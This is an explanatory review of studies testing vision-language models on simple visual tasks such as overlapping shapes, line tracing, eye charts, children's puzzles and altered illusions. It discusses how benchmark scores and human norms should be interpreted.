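In the letter task, neighbouring letters were one to three spaces apart. With three spaces, accuracy rose by 21 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 13 for GPT-4o, and reached 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its 40 remaining errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named a neighbouring letter only 12 times. It read the oval as part of the letter 13 times and answered "g" for "q" 15 times.

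The effect on counting was larger. When the shapes did not overlap, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% for circles and from 78% to 100% for pentagons. Claude 3 Sonnet, which had counted fewer than 2% of the overlapping pentagons correctly, gained 91 points, while GPT-4o gained only 22.

The researchers made the paths in the subway maps straighter, which also reduced crossings. They raised the probability that a path continues straight at each step from 0.33 to 0.6 and then 0.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 30 points, and GPT-4o gained only 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 99% on maps with one path per station and the straightest paths.

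These results are good evidence against the first two explanations, because a model that counts nine separate pentagons can interpret the question and count to nine. But the errors could still come from unfamiliar pictures, since separate shapes may be far more common in training images than overlapping ones.

Training seems to limit visual counting in some cases. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a VLM trained on synthetic images with at most 49 items. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on images with 50 or more items, although it could still count up to 99 characters in a text perfectly. Counting in one format is therefore weak evidence of counting in another. The limit from training cannot explain the spacing results, because the number of shapes stayed the same in those tests.

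Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also trained an open model, Bunny, on 10,000 to 100,000 images of two circles. It started at 17.1% on the overlap question and 11.7% on the touching question, and its best score after training was 36.8%. After training on 50,000 images, it sometimes gave no answer. Scores so far below 50% on a Yes-or-No question suggest a fault in the answer format or the training itself, so this trial is weak evidence about whether training can fix these failures.

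### Olympic rings and words in cells

Some errors came from the models' priors about what images contain. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" to 383 of 384 questions (99.74%) about images with more than five rings, with two questions for each of 192 images. Its overall score on the circles, 20.25%, is almost exactly what a program that always answered "5" would get.

Pentagons in the same arrangement provide a control, since they do not form a famous logo. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" for only 10.94% of the images with more than five pentagons. Claude 3 Sonnet answered "5" for 64.32% of the images with more than five circles, but for only 5.73% of those with more than five pentagons. Familiarity with the Olympic logo is therefore the likely cause of the wrong answers on circles, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect score on images with exactly five rings is no evidence that it counted them.

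Similar habits may explain other scores. GPT-4o counted four nested squares correctly 20% of the time and five nested squares 80% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro counted eight pentagons correctly 1% of the time and nine pentagons 64% of the time. Adding a shape should not make counting easier, so each model probably favoured an answer that happened to be right for the larger number. Testing a range of numbers reveals this, whereas a benchmark with only five squares or nine pentagons would have wrongly suggested that the models could count the shapes.

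Familiarity may also help models with grids. Adding a word to every cell left the lines unchanged but raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.13% to 53.03% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 59.84% to 88.68%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that models are more used to tables with text in them, though the models may also be counting the words instead of the cells. In either case, crowding alone cannot explain the errors, because both models did better on the more crowded images.

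### Examples, descriptions and longer reasoning

The researchers tried several ways to improve the models' accuracy without changing the images. Giving the models two solved examples lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the two-circle task from 91.66% to 77.93%, and GPT-4o's from 72.69% to 68.00%. Asking for a detailed description of the image before the answer lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy slightly, to 90.53%, and GPT-4o's to 65.62%.

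Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also asked to reproduce a few images from each task by writing drawing code in formats such as SVG and Python. The copies had roughly the right shapes but often had the wrong number of crossings, or circles that touched when the originals did not. Misunderstanding a question about touching or crossing cannot explain these mistakes, because the test didn't include one. They may, however, reflect the difficulty of writing accurate drawing code.

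Two early "slow-thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, scored lower on BlindTest than their ordinary counterparts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 71.59%, against 72.75% for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, and was 8 points worse on line crossings. The open model QVQ scored 11.65 points below Qwen2-VL. In one example, the reasoning text of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking contained the same wrong count of circles that the ordinary model gave. Both reasoning models date from around the end of 2024, so the result applies only to the first generation of such systems.

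### The same pattern as text and as squares

The grids with words suggest that models may locate text better than other marks. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested this by drawing the same patterns in two ways. The patterns were 15 grids, each 15 by 15, with 24 to 94 of the 225 cells filled. One version was an image of text, with "#" for a filled cell and "." for an empty one. The other showed black squares on white, without grid lines. The models had to transcribe the pattern without using code or image tools.

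Levental measured the share of all cells that a model transcribed correctly, and also the model's F1 score, which is based only on filled cells. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of cells reported as filled that really are filled, and R is the share of filled cells that the model reports as filled. F1 is high only if both P and R are high.

| Model | Cells correct, text | Cells correct, squares | F1, text | F1, squares |
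|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6% | 66.9% | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.3% | 65.9% | 84.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 83.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% | 28.7% |

For squares, a completely blank transcription would get about 73% of cells right, because about 60 cells were filled on average. Gemini only matched that accuracy, and the other two models fell below it.

The three models failed in different ways. Claude reported too few filled cells and put many of them in the wrong place. ChatGPT reported 112 to 133 filled cells on dense grids that had 78 to 94. Gemini did best on the sparsest grids of squares, where its F1 averaged 68%, but on denser ones it repeated the same L-shaped pattern whatever the image showed. Gemini also failed on the densest text grids.

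Shrinking the image might blur the cells, but Levental replies that this would affect both versions, and a solid square should survive blurring at least as well as a "#". The squares version might also be harder because its empty areas are blank, while the text version marks each empty cell with a dot that can be counted. Adding grid lines raised Claude's F1 by only 3 points, to 32.6%, so missing boundaries were probably not its main problem. Levental did not try grid lines with the other two models.

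Levental proposes that models behave as if they had one route for recognising text, which preserves position well, and a weaker one for everything else. The results fit this idea but do not establish it. Copying characters is a common training task, and models may have been trained much less on turning squares into symbols. The study ran each condition once, through the companies' web interfaces, and a second run with Gemini gave worse results than the one in the table. The exact figures are therefore rough, but a gap of 34 to 54 points in F1 is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

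### Comparing and tracing across an image

Most BlindTest questions concern a small area or a single count. Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, noted that newer models did better on such tests and asked whether they could also combine information from distant parts of an image. They gave the models one or two solved examples before each question. Their human baseline was a single evaluator, who scored 100% on the main versions of the first two tasks and 99.5% on the third.

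The first task shows an object made of two to six shapes, then a second image in which the whole object may have moved, turned or changed size. In half the cases, one part has also shifted on its own. The model must say whether the object is still the same. No model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing when the object's parts were connected. OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 12 to 17 points when the parts were separate, and also when the object stayed in the same place. Even then they were more than 25 points below the human evaluator.

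The second task is a scavenger hunt. Each shape in a grid has a label that names another shape, such as "red circle". The model starts at a given shape, follows the labels for two, three or four steps, and gives the colour of the last shape. With 11 colours, guessing is right about 9% of the time. Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than that. When asked about one label at a time, o4-mini read 20 out of 20 correctly, so reading the labels was not what held it back. A model that went to the wrong shape would often reach a label naming a shape that was not in the picture, which should have revealed the mistake, but Berman and Deng saw no model correct itself this way. The task combines several steps of reading and searching, so its errors are less purely perceptual than those in the two-circle task.

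In the third task, which is the most like the subway maps, the model must follow a wire from a numbered port to one of four to ten components. BlindTest's paths differ in colour, so a model can sometimes find the end of a path by matching colours instead of tracing it. Berman and Deng therefore included a version in which all the wires are the same colour. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 27% right on this version. Random guessing would get about 16%. The paper's figure for guessing is 14.3%, which is the chance of success with exactly seven components. All but one of the models did better when each wire had a unique colour.

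Berman and Deng then looked at how wire crossings affected the answers. Each crossing should give someone who traces a wire another chance to make a mistake, but should hardly affect someone who matches colours. When all the wires had the same colour, each extra crossing multiplied o4-mini's odds of a correct answer by about 0.49. With unique colours the factor was 0.95, too close to 1 to count as an effect. o4-mini may have traced wires badly when it had no alternative, or it may have used a more sophisticated shortcut. Berman and Deng could not determine which. For most of the weaker models, crossings had no clear effect in any version, which suggests that these models were not tracing at all.

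### Can captions recover what the models miss?

Singh, Gupta and Garg (2025), in *Are VLMs Really Blind*, argued that a better procedure could reveal abilities that direct questions miss. They used eight tasks, some adapted from BlindTest. A language model first picked keywords from the question, such as "count, intersections, circles". The VLM then wrote a caption using those keywords, and Gemini Flash answered the question from the caption alone.

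Average accuracy rose from 43.88% to 58.00% for GPT-4o mini, from 27.56% to 40.75% for the small open model PaliGemma, and from 39.63% to 44.00% for Gemini Flash. GPT-4o mini's accuracy at detecting whether two lines cross rose from 58% to 96%. Singh and colleagues found no consistent gain on counting tasks. GPT-4o mini stayed at about 21% on the subway paths but improved from 18% to 41% on nested squares.

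The procedure added a caption and also changed the model that gave the answer, so either could explain these gains. PaliGemma's score for counting line crossings rose from 3% to 49%. Guessing would score about a third, so 3% suggests that PaliGemma often failed to give a usable answer. Having Gemini Flash answer instead would have fixed that without any better perception. When Gemini Flash both wrote the captions and answered the questions, the answering model did not change, and the average gain was only about 4 points.

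Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had found that describing the image first made GPT-4o worse on the two circles. The two results are compatible because the studies used different models and procedures, and captions did not improve GPT-4o mini's score on the other study's circle task either (80% before and 79% after). Captions probably help when a model has the relevant information but does not use it in a direct answer, as LazyBench also found with photographs. They cannot help if they leave out the gap between the circles.

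Wording can matter even without captions. Trafton (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested models on images of objects arranged on a table, with questions such as whether one object is left of another. Small changes in wording lowered performance even when the descriptions were logically equivalent. BlindTest's two wordings only partly protect against this, so part of any single score may reflect the phrasing. The spacing results are more robust because the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only the images.

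### The word "blind"

The title of the BlindTest paper drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The first version described the models' vision as at best like that of a short-sighted person and at worst like that of an intelligent blind person making educated guesses. Simon Willison (2024) wrote in a blog post that the failures were interesting but did not justify that conclusion. He compared them to language models' inability to count the letters in a word, which does not make those models useless.

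The paper's own results support this criticism. GPT-4o answered 96% of the circle questions correctly when the gap was half a diameter, which a blind person could not do by guessing. Most models also improved sharply with more space. "Short-sighted" is a better comparison, though it does not fit Gemini 1.5 Pro's ring counts, which stayed inaccurate even when the rings were far apart.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues have since changed how they describe the problem. The latest version of their paper drops the comparison from its abstract, and its subtitle refers to a failure to translate visual features into words. A workshop version, *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words*, leaves out "blind". According to Wingard (2026), in *Doctoral student in CSSE is lead author on research paper*, a journal accepted an extended version in September 2026 that has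 "blind" in its title again and gives an average of 46% for eight models. In the same article, Rahmanzadehgervi says that a model may capture a tiny detail perfectly and then lose it before putting it into words. This claim is more specific than blindness, and researchers can test it by looking inside the models.

### Do failures on drawings matter in use?

Rahmanzadehgervi argues, Wingard reports, that real tasks depend on the abilities these drawings test, even though people rarely ask a VLM whether a magenta circle touches a blue one. A warehouse robot, for example, must judge where one object ends and another begins before it can grasp either safely. Nguyen added in TechTalks that some popular benchmarks contain many questions that models can answer without the image. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model sees well enough for practical work.

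Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also give examples from real images. Given a street map of New York, GPT-4o wrongly answered that Catherine Street crosses Market Street and named a playground near the supposed crossing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong about whether a note on a music sheet lay on a line. These examples show that similar errors can occur outside the benchmark, but the researchers selected them, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

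*GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests models more systematically on software interfaces, where they must find the on-screen item that an instruction refers to. Each test has two candidate items, and the instruction distinguishes them by a simple relation, such as which one is inside another or partly hidden. The five best models, which included GPT-5 and models from the Claude family, got 80% to 83% right when the relation was an item's position in a list. On containment, occlusion, alignment and proximity, all the models scored below 50%, mostly because they pointed to places outside both candidates. When they did choose one of the two, they picked the right one 54.8% of the time for containment and 55.4% for occlusion, which is statistically no better than chance.

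## Tests taken from eye clinics and child development

A neurologist can examine a stroke patient's vision without a theory about what is wrong. The patient takes a standard set of tests, called a battery, which covers abilities such as judging length, separating overlapping outlines and recognising faces. Scores from healthy people, called norms, show which results are unusual. Researchers can test a VLM the same way, without first suspecting that circles or crossing lines will cause trouble.

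The list of abilities still comes from human vision. Psychologists wrote the tests for abilities that brain damage can impair or that children learn at different ages, so there is probably no test for a weakness that no person has shown.

### Fifty-one tests of vision

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave 51 tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. Of these tests, 29 came from five clinical batteries and 22 from MindSet: Vision, a toolbox based on experimental psychology.

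| Battery | Tests | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Birmingham Object Recognition Battery | 15 | Say whether the gaps in two circles are in the same place |
| Leuven Perceptual Organization Screening Test | 11 | Match a shape to a version with a broken outline |
| Leuven Embedded Figures Test | 1 | Find which of three drawings contains a given figure |
| Hooper Visual Organization Test | 1 | Name an object from its cut-up pieces |
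| Dartmouth Face Perception Test | 1 | Choose which of three faces matches a target |
| MindSet: Vision | 22 | Name an object from its silhouette |

Published norms existed for 24 tests, and 60 people recruited online supplied norms for the rest. Clinicians usually call a score a deficit when it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this rule, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests with a known standard deviation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had them on 16. If human scores followed a bell curve, a healthy person would score that low on about one test in 50.

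The models matched or slightly outperformed people at naming ordinary objects, letters and shapes, even from outlines or silhouettes. They did much worse at comparing line lengths and circle sizes, matching unfamiliar shapes, and recognising things that overlapped. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, a news release from February 2026, reports that the models could match two sketchy drawings of spoons but did poorly at comparing the positions of the gaps in two circles.

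One pair of tests closely resembles the spacing experiments in BlindTest. The models named three letters about as well as people did when the letters were separate, but far less well when the same letters overlapped. The result was similar for three simple shapes. Tangtartharakul and Storrs took this comparison from a battery published in 1993, so a test designed for patients revealed much the same failure as drawings made to test VLMs.

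The number of deficits is less certain than the contrast between separate and overlapping letters. Each Leuven Perceptual Organization test has only five questions, so one answer moves the score by 20 points. The supplement also describes the same instruction for all eleven of these tests, to find a line drawing embedded in another, which suits only some of them. Most naming tasks were in the high-level group, while the low-level group was mainly comparisons, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect the type of question.

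A few of the MindSet tests have no objectively correct answer. In one, the model sees a circle partly hidden by a square and must choose whether a whole circle or a circle with a piece missing looks more similar to this image. People tend to choose the whole circle because they see it as continuing behind the square, and the test scores that choice as correct. All three models scored below chance, which shows a difference from human vision but not an error about a visible property.

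### Eye charts

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found in preliminary trials that GPT-4o read three kinds of eye chart very well: letter charts, contrast charts and the "tumbling E" chart, where every symbol is a capital E facing left, right, up or down. The symbols on all of these charts stand alone, unlike the shapes in BlindTest.

Later results are more mixed. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their consumer chat apps. It used four charts on which all 61 Es faced the same way, two charts with mixed directions, and an ordinary letter chart as a control. In the default fast mode, accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini to 97.0% for GPT. Grok's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 96.6% in its extended reasoning mode.

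The errors do not look like blurred vision. In fast mode, Claude got every symbol right on the chart of downward Es and every symbol wrong on the chart of upward Es, where it mostly answered "down". Yet it scored 98.7% on the mixed charts, so it could read upward Es there if those charts included a fair number of them. In fast mode, the models also gave every symbol on a uniform chart the same label in at least 96% of trials, so when they erred, they usually misread the largest Es as well as the smallest.

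An optometrist uses the chart to find the size at which a patient starts making mistakes. These models often had no such size, so converting their scores into a measure of visual acuity would make little sense. The narrow error margins that Wasif and colleagues report are also misleading, because the analysis counts 61 judgements when a model labels a whole chart "down", although the model has arguably made only one.

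The instructions also affected accuracy. A written rule for working out the direction from the E's spine raised Grok's fast-mode accuracy from 51.9% to 76.8%, but lowered Claude's by 8 points and Gemini's by nearly as much. These results weaken the idea that models read isolated symbols reliably. They do not contradict the BlindTest finding about crowding, because none of the charts varied the spacing between symbols independently.

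### Puzzles that young children can solve

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose the abilities tested in *BabyVision* from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They defined 22 types of question in four families: telling similar patterns apart, tracking lines, understanding space, and recognising visual patterns. For each type they chose four or five seed images, about 100 in all, and searched the web for similar ones. Annotators wrote questions for suitable images from a pool of about 4,000. The final set contains the 388 questions for which two experts agreed on the answer and how to reach it.

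Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model at the launch in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The table shows some of the hardest types and two on which Gemini did better.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the Lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 8.8% |
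| Find the Same | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Count 3D Blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Logic Patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| Lines Observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0.0% |

Each type has about 18 questions on average, so these scores are rough, but most of the gaps are very large. In one tracking puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. Models made similar mistakes on Berman and Deng's wires and the subway maps in BlindTest. Other types, such as paper folding and logic patterns, need more reasoning and are not low-level in the sense used here.

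Training on similar questions improved scores in most task families but not in tracking. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 new examples, rewarding correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They attribute the failures to visual detail that gets lost when a model puts it into words.

The comparison with children used a much smaller test. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 had one class period to answer 20 of the questions. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini was consistently above that average, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, or about four questions on a test of this length. The children also came from a single school population, so the ages give only a rough scale for comparing the models.

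### Right answers from misread pictures

*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) tests models on a list of abilities taken from psychology. It is modelled on the Test of Visual Perceptual Skills and the Motor-Free Visual Perception Test, which measure visual perception without requiring a person to draw or handle anything. A program generated its 1,758 images, which come with 2,612 questions across seven kinds of task, five of them in both flat and three-dimensional versions. The tasks include counting shapes, reading letters built from separate blocks, and finding the incomplete outline that would complete a given shape.

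Fifteen adults averaged 95.83% on the tests. Kanade and Ganu describe the top models as averaging below 50%, but in their results the best of the eleven models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 56.0% on the flat tasks and 53.1% on the others. The models had particular trouble reading letters built from three-dimensional blocks. People got 99.6% right, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 22.6%. Models that can read a page of print therefore have trouble with letters whose strokes are made of separate objects.

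The abilities this benchmark tests come from psychology, but Kanade and Ganu set the range of difficulty by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often. The benchmark is therefore less independent of model failures than its origins suggest, and the average scores depend on the range they chose. The human scores show that the questions were still easy for people.

Answer format also affects the scores. When Kanade and Ganu turned one shape-counting task into multiple choice, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 41.8%. They conclude that the model exploited cues in the options. But if there were four options, as in some of the benchmark's other tasks, a model that could answer 23.2% of the questions and picked at random on the rest would score 0.232 + 0.768 × 0.25 = 42.4%, so guessing could explain the whole increase.

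In a separate experiment, Kanade and Ganu tested whether a model that answers correctly has also read the picture correctly. They collected 150 diagram puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests and checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning by hand. Among its correct answers, 29.0% came with at least one error about what was in the picture, and only 54.8% had no errors. In one puzzle, the model correctly assigned a figure to one of two sets, but its reasoning misdescribed where the black squares were. In a separate question about the same picture, it counted two stars in a box that held four.

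The result is good evidence that final answers can hide misperceptions, but it does not show that 29% of the correct answers depended on them, because a model can mention a wrong detail that plays no part in its choice or pick the right option by luck. The sample is also small. There were at most 150 correct answers, so 29% of them is no more than 43.

### Classic illusions with the trick reversed

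A model can also give the right answer about a picture because its training data included a famous one like it. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small circles looks larger than the one surrounded by big circles. A model may answer "the same size" because it has compared the circles or because its training text often described the illusion.

To separate these possibilities, Sun, Li and colleagues altered 27 classic illusions so that the familiar answer became wrong (*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, 2026). In the Ebbinghaus picture, for example, they made the two central circles different sizes. They also made control versions of both the original and altered images by removing the surrounding pattern that creates the illusion. They asked two opposite questions about each image, such as whether the targets were the same and whether they were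 different. A model got credit only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%, as on MMVP.

To compare the effect of the alteration with and without the illusion, they divided one drop in accuracy by the other:

R = |original illusion − altered illusion| / |original control − altered control|

(The published formula adds 0.001 to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) R is above 1 if the alteration lowers a model's accuracy more when the familiar pattern is present.

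| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

GPT-5 detected about half of the changes when the illusion pattern was absent and almost none when it was present. Memory of the classic pictures is the most likely reason, much as familiarity with the Olympic logo seems to have made Gemini 1.5 Pro answer "5". But memory cannot explain everything, because GPT-5 still missed nearly half of the altered controls. Sun and colleagues describe a conflict between perception and memory in Claude Opus 4.1, and describe the Qwen2.5 models as limited by weak vision. The low R for the smallest Qwen model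 calls for caution because the model got only 22% of the original illusions right, so it had little accuracy to lose.

They also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on the altered images by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 can detect the difference once it stops relying on memory. But if it had started relying on the image instead, it should have kept most of its right answers on the originals. The instruction may mainly have changed its default answer from "same" to "different".

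### What human norms can show about a model

Some researchers object to giving AI systems human tests at all. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that scores are comparable between two populations only if the test measures the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. Its main example is a personality test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly concludes that questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality are not necessarily valid for language models, even when there is good evidence that they work for people.

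The objection is weaker for many vision tests, because the picture determines the right answer. A model that labels two lines of different lengths as equal is wrong, whatever the test measures in people. Human scores are still useful because they show that the question is clear and the difference visible. They are needed even more for tests like the partly hidden circle, where human responses define the right answer.

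Norms are less useful for judging how large a failure is. Suppose people average 98% on one test with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 80% on another with a standard deviation of 12. A model that scores 95% on the first has a clinical deficit, while one that scores 57% on the second does not. Doctors use the rule to judge how unusual a patient is among people, and it was not meant to rank a model's faults by importance.

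Human diagnoses don't apply directly to the models either. The University of Auckland release compares the models' results to visual form agnosia, a difficulty with shapes and patterns that can follow damage to the visual cortex. Most people with that condition also have trouble recognising objects, but the models did not. Storrs calls the models' pattern "incredibly rare" in humans. Clinicians can use a short test because they know from many patients which abilities tend to fail together, but those abilities may not fail together in a VLM. Comparisons with a child's age have a similar problem, because VLMs can do things that no three-year-old can, such as summarise a legal contract.

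In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) adapted 20 visual tests from a battery published in 1976. In an updated version of the study, they ran the tests on 39 models. GPT-5.5 did best with 55.9%, compared with 78.8% for university students. On a test of whether two pictures are identical, most models scored between 30% and 60%. Huang, Dai and colleagues would expect a person either to get nearly everything right or to do no better than chance, and they interpret the middling scores as a sign that the models lack genuine reasoning.

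The scoring helps explain the pattern. Guessing would score 3.13% on this test, or 1 in 32, which suggests that a model had to get five yes-or-no answers right to earn one point. If its errors were independent, a model would need about 87% accuracy on single answers to score 50%, because 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. Such a model would answer most questions correctly, though it would still make occasional mistakes on a task that most people find easy.

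## Repeated testing of the models in use in 2026

Most of the models described so far are out of date, and most of their scores are based on one answer per question. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, tests 18 models that were current that month and repeats each question six times. Of its 544 elementary questions, 316 include an image. The models worked without search or code, so they could not crop or measure the images.

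### How the exam was built

Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social-media posts about simple mistakes by AI models. They sorted the mistakes into narrow abilities, such as counting objects or following an arrow, and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain, need no expertise, and make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had to fail the question at least once in four attempts.

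The writers used each surviving question as the seed of a family, adding variants that changed the names, the layout or the picture but tested the same skill. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter in every word, and a variant asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Every variant also had to be answered incorrectly by at least one model.

Four people then tried each seed with only pen and paper, and Kelly and colleagues dropped its family if fewer than three solved the seed. An audit for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys removed another 115 families. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions each.

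Because of this filtering, the scores do not estimate how often models fail on everyday images. They are a fairer guide to differences between the newer models, since 16 of the 18 came out after the writing had finished. Some visual questions also test other skills; for example, finding the third letter of a word requires some spelling as well as colour perception.

### From one right answer to sixteen

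Kelly and colleagues use the six answers to each question to estimate the chance that four attempts would all be right. If c of the six are right, the estimate is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), the share of all possible sets of four answers that contain no mistake. It is 1 when all six answers are right, 1/3 when five are, 1/15 when four are, and 0 otherwise. A family's score is the product of the estimates for its four questions, which gives the chance that all sixteen attempts would be right. One wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore lowers its score from 100% to 33%.

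A model that gets 97% of its answers right can have very different clean-sweep scores, depending on where its errors fall:

| How the errors fall | Single answers right | Clean sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, on any attempt at any question | 97% | 0.97¹⁶ = 61% |
| Always on the same 3% of questions, each in a different family | 97% | 88% |
| Always on the same 3% of families, on all four questions | 97% | 97% |

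The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and averaged 85.8% on clean sweeps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on clean sweeps. If its errors were independent, it would have scored only about 70% on clean sweeps, so its mistakes must be concentrated on a few questions. It was right at least once in four attempts on 97.9% of the questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so it rarely got a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. It got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was less consistent. It answered 98.4% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts but only 95.8% all four times, and it scored 86.9% on clean sweeps.

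Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they gave at least one right answer in almost every family. That standard is very easy to meet, since a model meets it even if it always misreads one of a family's four pictures. Astra's errors roughly fit this pattern. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in clean sweeps came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

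Different models often fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three questions combined. The variant seems to be hard for the models, although a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. Kelly and colleagues checked the family by hand, but the independent human raters tried only the seed questions.

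People would not always answer every attempt at a seed correctly either. The raters answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, which is below the single-answer accuracy of the twelve best models on the whole exam. If human errors were independent, people would get every attempt at a seed right only 21% of the time. They would probably do better than that, since someone who has understood a picture once is likely to understand it again, but the raters attempted each seed only once, so their results cannot confirm this.

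Vision questions were harder than mathematical and rule-following questions for the models, but not for people. On the original 315 seeds, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rules (76%). On the final seeds, the 18 models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rules.

### Errors of position, path and count

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed answer for each question that a model missed and assign a cause. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. It labelled 31% of the wrong answers as misreadings of where something was, which way it pointed or where a path led, and another 23% as counting mistakes. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling, chose the same cause in 84% of cases, and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

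In 173 of the 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Of all the failures, 16% involved something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as keys bunched on a ring. Overlap also made the circles and pentagons in BlindTest hard to count.

The 73% figure reflects the weak models more than the strong ones. The five best models gave only 9% of the wrong answers, while the two weakest, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave a third. Questions with images also make up 58% of the exam, so most errors would involve images even if they were spread evenly across questions. The clean-sweep scores by category are better evidence about the leading models. In the table, "vision" covers colours, counting, text in images, arrows and charts.

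| Model | Single answers | Clean sweeps, all | Clean sweeps, mathematics and rules | Clean sweeps, vision | Clean sweeps, vision, low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
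| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on reasoning and language (88.9%) than on vision, so vision is no longer a special weakness of that model. The other five models scored at least 14 points lower on vision than on mathematics and rules. There are only 51 vision families, so the margins of error are about 8 to 13 points either way, and the order of neighbouring models could easily change. A few of Claude Fable 5.2's failures were refusals or answers that ran out of space. Counting those as correct would raise its overall score from 73.7% to 76.9%.

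### What extra reasoning changes

Users can often set how much reasoning current models write out before answering, known as effort. More reasoning did little to improve vision scores. Three of the six models in the table scored slightly higher on vision at low effort than at high effort, though these differences are within the margin of error. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its clean sweeps on mathematics and rules from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A ceiling cannot explain the smaller gain, because the vision score still had plenty of room to rise.

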